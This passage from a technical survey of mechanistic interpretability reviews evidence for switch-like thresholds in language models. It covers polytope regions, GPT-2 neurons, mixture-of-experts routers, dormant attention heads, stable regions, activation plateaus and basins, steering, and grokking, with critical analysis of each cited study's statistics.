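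Computing one rule takes only a series of matrix multiplications, even in a larger network, but the result is hard to use. A ReLU layer with the dimensions of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small would have 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. Describing the region around one input could take 3,072 inequalities with 768 coefficients each, or about 2.4 million numbers. Such a layer can have more than 10^700 regions, so two different inputs would probably almost never share one, and a full account would need about as many exact rules as there are inputs.

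### Grouping the regions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, kept the linear regions, which are polytopes (flat-sided shapes), but tried to describe them in groups. They coded each region with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off, and measured the distance between two regions by the number of neurons whose state differs.

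Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so Black and colleagues expect them to have similar rules, provided that no neuron has unusually large weights. This condition matters for switches. When x crosses 0.45 in the two-ReLU switch, only one neuron changes state, but the slope goes from 0 to 10. The distance between two regions' codes can therefore be small even where the function changes most sharply.

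Black and colleagues were motivated by a weakness in describing activations by directions alone. In a fully linear network, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant should leave the predicted class unchanged. But in InceptionV1, an image classifier, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah" because the larger activations pushed some later neurons across their thresholds. Black and colleagues made three predictions about where such changes happen.

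They first predicted that a direction that responds to several unrelated things passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. Clusters of activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did mostly have one meaning, and so did clusters of the on-off codes, which leave out the activations' exact sizes. However, most of the 64 directions they extracted from a layer of GPT-2 Small with a standard factorisation method also had a single meaning. The evidence supports the idea that regions are meaningful, but it does not show that directions are inadequate.

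They also predicted more borders between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To test this, they divided the number of neurons that changed state between two images by the distance between the images' activations. This ratio was higher for images of different classes in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers.

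The third prediction had less support. If a direction's meaning changes at borders, then scaling an activation should change the predicted class where borders are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of borders about halfway between the original activation and zero. But when they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed where there were few borders.

One possible explanation for this mismatch is that border density counts every neuron equally, whereas a change of class depends on how strongly each neuron affects the output. A hundred neurons with tiny outgoing weights produce a dense band of borders with almost no effect on the output, while one neuron with a large weight produces a sharp turn in an area with few borders. The predicted class can also change within a single linear region, without crossing a border. Stable regions therefore divide the same space differently,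 since they are defined by how little the output changes.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth the effort, and they found no way to break a region's meaning down into features that could be understood separately. GELU and softmax blur or curve the borders between regions, and attention multiplies quantities from different positions, so the approach is not even exact in most transformers.

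### Default-on neurons in GPT-2 Small

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) makes the most direct recent claim that a language model contains switches. It argues that feed-forward layers make binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing, while the signals they process remain continuous. The experiments used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

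Balogh first fitted the best linear approximation to each layer and took the remaining error as the layer's nonlinear part. If that part were smooth, a polynomial might predict it. For the 10% of tokens with the largest errors, polynomials of degree 2 to 7 reached an R² of at most 0.06 in layer 9 and 0.26 in layer 11, the last layer. Fitting each cluster of layer 9 tokens separately gave an R² of at most 0.021. The exception was paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic reached an R² of 0.45.

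These failures are weak evidence of switches. The fits used 50 input dimensions and about 10,000 tokens, 70% of them for fitting. A cubic with all its cross-terms would have 23,426 coefficients, far more than there were tokens, so a smooth function could easily fail this test for lack of data. If the polynomials instead left out the cross-terms, they would miss any smooth interaction between inputs.

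The positive evidence comes from Balogh, who counted a neuron as on when its GELU output exceeded 0.1 and compared the most linear quarter of tokens with the most nonlinear 5%. In layer 11, seven neurons were on for 75% to 99% of the linear tokens but only 16% to 26% of the nonlinear ones. Another neuron, N2123, was on for 0.4% of the linear tokens and 80.7% of the nonlinear ones. Balogh calls the seven a consensus and N2123 an exception handler.

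Balogh then grouped all tokens by how many of the seven default-on neurons were on. For each group, Balogh measured how often N2123 was on, how large the layer's output was, and how much the model's perplexity rose when the whole layer's output was set to zero. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

| Default-on neurons that are on | Share of tokens | N2123 on | Size of layer output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
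|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% |

The eight neurons carry information about how much the layer matters for a token. Removing the layer worsens performance by 43.3% when none of the seven is on and by 10.1% when all seven are.

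Balogh goes further and argues that the layer's contribution is noise when all seven agree, because it then lowers the average probability of the correct token to 0.85 times its value without the layer. But removing the layer from those tokens still raises perplexity, the usual measure of prediction quality, by 10.1%. The two results can both hold because perplexity heavily penalises very low probabilities for the correct token.

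### Are these neurons switches?

Balogh describes N2123 and the default-on neurons as 93% to 98% mutually exclusive, and calls this a "hard IF/ELSE". Exclusivity here is measured between N2123 and one default-on neuron, as the share of tokens with exactly one of the pair on, among those with at least one on. For the default-on neuron N2, it is 95.7%.

That figure should be compared with the exclusivity expected if the two neurons were independent. N2123 is on for 11.3% of tokens and N2 for 78.3%, so under independence both would be on for 8.8% of tokens and at least one for 80.8%, which gives an exclusivity of 89%. This baseline is high because N2123 is rarely on, so the tokens where both neurons are on can only be a small share of those where at least one is.

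N2 is on for 18,259 of the roughly 56,500 tokens that turn N2123 on, or about a third, and for about 84% of tokens when N2123 is off. If the two neurons were independent, N2 would be on for 78% of tokens in both cases. The neurons therefore have a strong tendency not to fire together, but the exceptions are too common for this to be a hard IF/ELSE.

The claim that on-off states preserve the routing decision has a similar problem. Balogh trained a classifier on eight neurons to predict whether a token was in the most nonlinear quarter. It was right 79.2% of the time with on-off values and 78.8% with the full activations. A classifier that always answers "no" would be right 75% of the time. Converting activations to on-off values didn't reduce accuracy, but the full activations were only 3.8 points better than always answering "no". For predicting the size of the layer's output, where the activations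 carried more information, the conversion reduced R² from 0.36 to 0.22.

One of Balogh's robustness checks also gives some evidence against switching. If a neuron were cleanly on or off, the share of tokens that turn it on would barely depend on the cut-off.

| Cut-off on GELU output | N2123 on | Default-on neurons on, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.10 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.50 | 7.9% | 50.9% |
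| 1.00 | 6.2% | 23.4% |

On average, the default-on neurons have an output between 0.01 and 1 for 56% of tokens. These outputs correspond to GELU inputs between about 0.02 and 1.1, where the function curves upwards. The default-on neurons therefore seem to operate in GELU's transition for most tokens, although Balogh suggests that the trained network avoids the transition and uses the flat part. As with sparse autoencoders, the analyst's cut-off partly determines what is recorded as on or off.

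The eight groups of tokens show no jump either. The damage from removing the layer falls unevenly but gradually from 43.3% to 10.1%. Individual tokens could still switch sharply, because the average would also decline gradually if many tokens each switched at a different count. Response curves for individual tokens would show whether they do.

Balogh's controls rule out some simpler explanations. Across 1,000 random sets of seven often-active neurons and one rarely active one, the largest drop was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94 for N2123. The comparison is too generous to the real set, though, because its eight neurons came from a search through 3,072 for the strongest contrast, while the random sets were not selected this way. High exclusivity alone was common, since 220 of the random sets scored above the real one.

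In the most informative experiment, setting only N2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% in every group, and forcing it on when all seven agreed also had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that N2123 indicates which tokens need the layer but doesn't control what the layer does. Activation patching would give N2123 a score near zero, which would be correct for its individual effect. Backup components could still hide a joint effect, as in an OR gate.

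The clean pattern did not recur in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. In Medium, N2123 was on for about 2% of tokens whatever the other neurons did. In Large, the rate rose slightly as more of the other neurons came on, the reverse of the pattern in Small. But Balogh tested the same neuron numbers in all three models, and neuron 2123 in one model has no relation to neuron 2123 in another. Layer 11 is the last layer in Small but a middle layer in Medium, which has 24 layers. Searching each model separately might find different neurons with the same roles. Even within GPT-2 Small, no other layer had more than three default-on neurons, and layers 1 to 6 had none.

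Balogh suggests that layer capacity explains the apparent difference. A layer with only 3,072 neurons may have to switch sharply because it lacks the capacity for anything smoother, while the wider layers of larger models may not need to. If so, switching should be stronger in even narrower models and might return in large models after pruning. The hypothesis is sensible, but the evidence for it is the same comparison between models that it is meant to explain, so it would lose most of its support if a proper search found the pattern in Medium or Large.

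### Routers, where the switch is part of the design

In a mixture-of-experts model, where a router picks a few expert sub-networks for each token, there is no doubt that a switch exists. If only one expert runs, the layer's output is

y = g_e(x) · E_e(x), where e is the expert with the highest score

E_e is the chosen expert's output and g_e is its router weight. The gradient of g_e(x)E_e(x) with respect to x has one term for the change in the weight and another for the change in the expert's output. It has no term for a change in e, because a tiny change to x almost never changes which expert is chosen. The outputs of the other experts don't contribute to the gradient either, because the backward pass differentiates only the computation that ran.

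Suppose expert A always outputs −1 and expert B always outputs +1. The router gives B the weight sigmoid(4(x − 0.5)) and gives A the rest, so the choice changes at x = 0.5. When x moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the methods give these results:

| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at x = 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Integrated gradients, many steps | 0.20 |
| Rerun at x = 0.6 with expert A held in place | 0.20 |
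| Rerun at x = 0.6 with a free choice of expert | 1.20 |

Integrated gradients misses any exact jump, and here the jump accounts for 1.00 of the change. Some designs rescale the weights of the chosen experts to sum to 1. If only one expert is chosen, its weight is then always 1, and both gradient methods would give exactly zero even though the output changed by 2.

The last two rows suggest a simple way to measure what routing contributes. An experimenter can patch an activation twice, once with the original experts fixed and once with the router rerun. The difference between the two effects is due to the change of experts. Reporting only one of them could be misleading, since a rerun with fixed experts, like the gradient, misses the effect of switching experts.

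Thresholds are much easier to locate in a router than in an ordinary layer, because jumps occur only where the scores of an active and an inactive expert tie, and one forward pass gives all the scores. The gap between the lowest-scoring expert that runs and the highest-scoring one that doesn't shows how close a token is to switching experts. Researchers can use this gap to decide which tokens need a rerun.

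A discrete choice can still have a small effect. Suppose eight experts run, and one of them has a weight of 0.05. If another expert replaces it at the same weight, the output changes by 0.05 times the difference between the two experts' outputs. When those outputs are similar, the jump in the response curve is very small. The fact that a router is discrete therefore doesn't show that it controls a behaviour, or which property of the text it responds to.

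Balogh compares GPT-2's default-on neurons to such a router. The comparison is loose, because all 3,072 neurons in an ordinary layer run for every token. Removing N2123 also has no measurable effect, whereas changing a router's choice replaces one computation with another.

### Attention heads that go dormant

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a convincing switch-like component in attention, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. The head spread its attention over relevant tokens in GitHub code but gave most of it to the first token in Wikipedia text. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

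The first token serves as an off position for attention heads. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, but it can attend to a token whose value vector is very small, and then it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on an artificial task. After most characters, the next one was drawn with fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else.

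Removing components confirmed the division of labour. Without attention, the model could no longer copy but predicted the other characters as well as before. Without the feed-forward layer, it still copied better than chance, but its other predictions became nearly random.

Their simplified model of this head gives the response curve. If the first token has a score of α and each of M other tokens has a score of 0, the first token's share of the attention is

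e^α / (e^α + M) = sigmoid(α − ln M)

This is a sigmoid switch with its threshold at ln M. With 100 other tokens, the first token gets half the attention at α = 4.6 and 99% at α = 9.2. A linear estimate at α = 9.2 predicts that lowering α to 0 would reduce the share by 0.09, but the true reduction is 0.98. Attribution patching is therefore likely to miss a dormant head.

Longer training can make this worse. In the simplified model, if the first token's value vector contributes nothing useful, α keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The extra attention then helps keep the value vector small. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU attention in the artificial task, the model still learned the task without forming a sink.

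They also found signs that the off state holds steady across many inputs, as a switch requires. In the artificial task, all non-trigger characters came to give the first token nearly the same high score. In the language model OLMo-7B, they added 128 different tokens to the end of one phrase, and the scores for the first token varied much less than those for ordinary tokens.

The experiment on Llama succeeded because it removed the head's whole output, which avoids the flat gradient, and because it measured code and prose separately. If code had made up 5% of a mixed test set, the average would have shown only about a twentieth of the head's effect on code, and a search over average effects could easily have missed the head.

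Comparing code with prose tests only two points on the head's response curve. The comparison shows that the head matters and roughly what activates it, but not how it responds to intermediate text, such as prose with a few variable names or a file that is mostly comments. Guo and colleagues report many other heads in Llama 2-7B that are active in some contexts and dormant in others, and the conditions that activate them may be harder to describe.

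## Plateaus and boundaries found by finite perturbation

An interpolation sweep can fill in the response curve between two inputs such as code and prose. Janiak and colleagues carried it out in three steps:

1. They ran a model on prompts A and B and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token, which gave two vectors, a and b.
2. They reran the model on prompt A with a replaced by a + α(b − a), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1.
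3. For each value, they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its value in the unmodified run, and divided this distance by its value at α = 1.

All the later layers run in full at every step, so the curve reflects every softmax and neuron that the change affects. A gradient at α = 0 could miss a threshold farther along, but the sweep crosses it and shows where it is.

This takes 50 forward passes per pair of prompts, which is practical when the experimenter moves a whole vector at once. Sweeping each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small separately would take 7,200 passes per pair. The whole-vector sweep doesn't show which component causes a jump, and either kind of sweep may pass through vectors that no ordinary text would produce.

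The sweep's fifty values are about 0.02 apart, so the steepest slope it can measure is 49. If the hard switch's threshold fell midway between two values, its measured slope would be 38 instead of 50, which is hard to distinguish from an exact jump. A second sweep over only the steep part would distinguish the two with little extra compute.

### Stable regions

In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same prompt ending in "was in". The curve was flat near both ends and jumped in between. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same prompt ending in "dust", the curve was nearly straight. They found the same contrast in two more dissimilar pairs and two more similar ones. They interpret this to mean that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and similar prompts share one. The contrast was weaker in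 larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions between similar prompts.

They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and tested five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in the middle for larger models. The steepening during training levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Depth might explain part of the effect, because OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16, and slopes multiply from layer to layer.

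Geometry could also steepen the curves a little. A straight line between two vectors of equal length passes closest to the origin at its midpoint, so the direction changes fastest there. For two vectors at right angles, it changes twice as fast at α = 0.5 as at either end. The later layers normalise their inputs, so they respond mainly to direction. But the randomly initialised models also normalise their vectors, and their curves were almost straight, so this effect is unlikely to be the main cause of the jumps.

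Stable regions seem to be far larger than the linear regions of a piecewise-linear network. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last feed-forward layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of a sweep. They found hundreds or thousands, although the output usually jumped only once. The count underestimates the number of borders crossed, since it covers one layer and omits gates that flipped and flipped back. Crossing most of these borders evidently changes the output very little.

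The researchers took a two-dimensional slice through three activations in OLMo-7B and coloured each point by which of the three corresponding outputs the model's output most resembled. The colours blended smoothly early in training but later formed solid patches with narrow borders, and a few patches seemed to split in two. When the researchers varied the vector after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, the curves were smoother but still jumped. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with "a notable exception of Gemma".

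### When a straight line looks like a switch

A jump in a response curve may come from the way the experimenter measures the output. Suppose that the later layers respond linearly and that only two next tokens are possible. As α goes from 0 to 1, the logit of B's token minus the logit of A's token rises steadily from −5 to 5. Other measures of the same output look different:

| α | Logit difference | Probability of B's token | KL divergence from the clean output, share of final value |
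|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 92% | 51% |
| 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 100% |

The probability has a plateau at each end because of the final softmax. KL divergence and cosine distance both start flat, because their slope is zero at the clean output. An experimenter who recorded only the most likely token would see an exact jump at α = 0.5. (The dispute over whether large models acquire abilities suddenly raises the same issue.)

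Janiak and colleagues' main measure avoids this problem because they measured distances between vectors before the softmax. They also plotted the logit difference for their three dissimilar pairs, and it jumped in much the same way. For these pairs, then, the threshold is inside the network, not in the conversion to probabilities. The same plot for the 1,000 pairs would be useful.

### The shape of a plateau

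One theory of why networks have plateaus starts from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so each active feature produces faint false signals for others. To compute with such features, a network has to suppress the false signals and let the real ones through. It should therefore react more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equal push split between two.

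Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the resulting change near the end of the network. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the median change over 30 short web texts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest change that the less effective direction could produce.

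They applied the rotation early in the network, usually at layer 2, because plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, had studied where in a network plateaus arise.

For two directions, the breaking points of all their mixtures form a curve. Let x and y be the amounts of each direction in a mixture when the plateau breaks, with each amount divided by what that direction needs on its own. The researchers fitted

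x^p + y^p = 1

With p = 2, the curve is a quarter of a circle, and only the total size of the push matters. As p grows, the curve approaches two sides of a square. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and the plateau ends only when the amount in one direction reaches its threshold. A push split equally between the two directions must then be about 41% larger (a factor of √2) than a push along one direction to end the plateau.

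The candidate features included contrastive directions, which are average differences between activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the directions that most affect later layers. The results for Gemma-2-9B were as follows.

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.19 | 2.28 |
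| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 |

Differences between random activations are the strictest control, because they vary in the same way as real activations but have no common meaning. Lee and Heimersheim's *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* showed that the choice of control can change a result. With a better baseline, the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders no longer had an abnormally large effect on the model's predictions.

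Contrastive directions also had an average p above 2 in five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and with other layers, texts and thresholds. The effect remained when the researchers changed the output measure to cosine distance or KL divergence. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

The effect is real but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go 4.6% farther than a push along either one alone (measured by the sine of the angle), which is about a ninth of the way from the circle to the square. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They support this with a toy network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. Its true feature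 directions gave p between 3 and 3.4, but directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6. Some of the suppression is built into the toy network, because its activation function, tanh³, is very flat around zero. The researchers put little weight on its exact values.

Because p describes the shape of the plateau's edge and not its steepness, a value above 2 is not evidence of a switch. The function (|x|^2.3 + |y|^2.3)^(1/2.3) has p = 2.3, yet it rises in a straight line in every direction from zero and has no plateau. Conversely, sigmoid(200(x² + y² − 0.5)) is very steep and has p = 2. The results for Gemma-2-9B therefore don't contradict Janiak and colleagues' exception, because a response without a plateau still crosses the threshold at some angle and so has a "plateau-breaking angle".

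Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider other explanations. Plateaus might reflect a general robustness acquired in training and unrelated to superposition. Natural activations may also lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and later layers may correct small deviations from it. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that p > 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

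### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, published this month, moved activations around a circle centred on the origin. Every point on the circle has the same length, which removes the geometric effect of a straight line. For an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, the path is

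γ(θ) = |x| · (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ)

where |x| is the length of x and x̂ is x divided by that length. The researchers passed the path through several layers and calculated the speed, meaning how fast the output moved as θ changed. Speed is the slope of a response curve. A basin is a stretch of low speed, and a barrier is a peak between two basins.

Circles through two natural activations usually had a basin around each activation and a barrier between them. The researchers compared these pairs with pairs of artificial activations, which they either drew from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations or made by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. Artificial pairs generally shared a single basin. Barrier height separated a fresh set of 128 natural pairs from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.984 for Gaussian pairs and 0.980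 to 0.996 for shuffled pairs, in models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families.

These figures don't measure how steep the barriers are, because gentle barriers could separate the pairs as well as sharp ones. The barriers seem to come from several layers acting together, because the speed curves for a single layer looked much the same for natural and artificial activations.

An older result on GPT-2 is consistent with this. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built activations by adding up sparse autoencoder features. These lacked plateaus like those around real activations, so a sum of known features may not be enough to reproduce a model's response to large changes.

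Later layers also seem to pull artificial activations back towards natural ones. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiments, natural activations generally grew in length from layer to layer, while the artificial ones, which were Gaussian or shuffled, shrank at many layers. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at the same rate as the natural ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction spread across the network, rather than as self-repair, which compensates for a missing component.

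In some of these experiments, the researchers removed all the text before the token being studied except the beginning-of-sequence marker. This isolates the feed-forward layers, which they believe do most of the correction. It also removes most of what attention heads would normally attend to, so the sweeps can't detect switches that depend on earlier text. Length growth looked similar with the text left in. Finlayson and colleagues describe the work as largely exploratory, and an automated research agent ran several early experiments with human feedback.

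### Steering from one basin to another

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, often the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. If each kind's activations lie in their own basin, steering should have little effect until it moves the activation over the barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The activations lay in one basin during an ordinary answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and in another during a refusal to explain how to poison someone. When the researchers moved the activation at the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations for the following tokens stayed in that basin without further steering.

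This example shows that one large push can be enough. It doesn't show that the basin alone kept the refusal going, because the first words of a refusal become part of the model's input once it writes them.

Along directions between English, Chinese and Greek in Llama 3.1 8B, each language had its own basin, and English had the largest. As the researchers moved activations from English towards Chinese, the model's preferred next token changed from English to Chinese script between the two basins. They used the basins to choose a separate steering strength for each token, sweeping along the steering direction and stopping where speed was lowest in the neighbouring basin. They tested 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, the source they had used to tune the fixed strength, and 10,000 from other web pages. The table gives the share of tokens whose preferred next token was in Chinese or in another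 script, excluding punctuation and other neutral tokens.

| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other script, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Other script, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen by basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Choosing the strength by basin beat the best fixed strength on both sets, and all the differences were statistically significant. On web text, it reduced output in other scripts by 1.6 percentage points (19% in relative terms) and increased Chinese output by 3.1 points (4%). On Wikipedia, the gains were only 0.6 and 1.0 points. The last row shows how well the best strength for each token would do, and on Wikipedia choosing by basin closed only about 9% of the gap to it.

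The comparison supports the idea that basins matter for steering, but it doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for the gain. Adding a vector of fixed length rotates a short activation more than a long one, so any rule that adapts to each activation might help. Rotating every activation by the same angle would be a good control.

### Steering strength and the number of examples

A sweep can also vary the steering strength or the number of examples in the prompt. A model can pick up a behaviour from these examples through in-context learning, and the change can look sudden. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) varied both quantities together in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic one, then asked whether it would say statements typical of that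 persona. At each number of examples, they also steered the model towards or away from the persona.

The probability of an answer that matched the persona followed an S-shaped curve in both cases. Their model of it adds the two influences:

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−c)

The log odds are the logarithm of the persona's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, where b describes the model's initial leaning and c makes each further example count for less. With the hypothetical values a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and c = 0.5, the formula gives:

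| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

Steering moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 4. In general, the halfway point is N\* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−c)). The fitted model predicted probabilities at held-out steering strengths with an average correlation of 0.98, and predicted N\* with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for a Qwen and a Gemma model, except that the correlation for N\* was lower in Qwen, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B needed fewer examples to adopt the persona.

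Bigelow and colleagues' formula has no threshold, although they describe the two sides of N\* as distinct phases and warn that behaviour could change suddenly at the boundary. The log odds rise linearly with steering strength and along a smooth, flattening curve with the number of examples. The S-shape appears only when the sigmoid converts log odds to probability, so the apparent switch disappears if the output is measured in log odds. The warning is still useful in practice because users see the answers, not the log odds.

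The experiment does not rule out sharper behaviour inside the network. A good fit to probabilities is weak evidence about the ends of the curve, because log odds of 4 and 8 both give probabilities close to 1. Log odds that levelled off at 4 would fit the probabilities almost as well as a straight line would.

Averaging is a bigger concern, as with Balogh's groups of tokens. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random combinations of examples and question. If each combination produced an abrupt jump at a single steering strength, and those strengths followed a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution, the average would be exactly the sigmoid their model predicts. They note that their model fits the averages better than it fits the raw data. Plotting the logit difference for single prompts would show whether the smooth curve comes from gradual responses or from many separate jumps.

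The formula also fails when steering is strong. It held only for m between −1.5 and 1.5 for the moral-nihilism personas, and between −3 and 3 for the darker personas. Beyond some strength, which varied between datasets, the share of matching answers moved towards 50% even after many examples. Half of the questions had "yes" as the matching answer, so a model would score 50% whether it answered at random or said "yes" to everything. One possible explanation, based on Finlayson and colleagues' picture, is that a large enough push overshoots the target basin.

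### Commitment during generation

A model might also switch while it is generating text. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that a model commits to a false answer almost immediately and that this answer is then hard to reverse. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For instance, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with "Naypyidaw" and sometimes with "Yangon", the former capital.

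All runs for a prompt start from the same input, so the output distributions of correct and false runs were necessarily identical before the first new token. One token later they were usually far apart, a change Akarlar calls discontinuous. By then the inputs differed, since one run had "Naypyidaw" in its input and another had "Yangon". The discrete choice came from random sampling, and even a network with no internal threshold would give different predictions for different inputs. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of this divergence and not its cause.

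The causal evidence comes from activation patching just after the first token. The researcher replaced the activation at one layer of a false run with the one from a correct run, and then did the reverse. At the most effective layers, the first patch corrected the answer in 33.3% of trials and the reverse patch corrupted it in 87.5%. The averages over all 28 layers were 16.0% and 68.5%. He interprets false answers as a deep basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

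The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. When Akarlar resampled the same prompts without any patch, only 10.4% of the completions were correct, and the rest were false or unclassifiable. If patching merely disrupted a run and the model then continued as if from a fresh sample, correction would succeed about 10% of the time and corruption perhaps several times as often, even without basins. Akarlar tested patches from unrelated prompts and from other false runs, but reported these controls only for correction. The same controls for corruption would show how much of the 87.5% is due to the false activation itself.

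The claim that correction takes sustained effort is also uncertain. At layer 20, the success rate rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four. Each rate comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. The same single-step patch succeeded in 20.8% and 29.2% of trials in two other sweeps. The single-step rate therefore varied between sweeps by almost as much as the gain from patching four steps instead of one.

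A better test would be a sweep that keeps the first token the same in both runs, moves the activation from its correct to its false value in small steps, and records the logit difference at the next token. Basins would appear as flat stretches around the two ends. A wider stretch around the false answer would be direct evidence for the asymmetry.

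## Sudden changes during training

All the tests described so far held a network's weights fixed and varied an input or an activation. A change during training is phase-like if a small difference in training time, data or model size produces a large difference in behaviour. Such a change doesn't imply that the trained network contains a switch, and the sharp edges of stable regions don't imply that the network learned suddenly.

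Physicists define a phase transition more strictly. A finite system always changes smoothly, however steeply, and a true jump or kink exists only in the limit of infinite size. A single steep curve can't distinguish a phase transition from a smooth crossover, so physicists compare the same curve at several system sizes. Suppose a behaviour depends on the amount of data x as sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)). If k is 20 in one system and 200 in another ten times as large, the width of the change shrinks from 0.22 to 0.022 and appears to approach zero, as it would in a phase transition. If k stays at 20 at every size, the change is only a crossover. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, also requires the measured quantity to track a mechanism people can interpret.

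Tools for studying training differ in whether they can find a change that researchers don't already know about, and in whether they identify the new mechanism or only show when it appeared.

### Grokking on modular addition

The best-understood sudden change is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then climbed to nearly 100%.

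They took the finished network apart and found an algorithm with three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into waves in a + b, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrix gives each possible answer c a logit that adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies.

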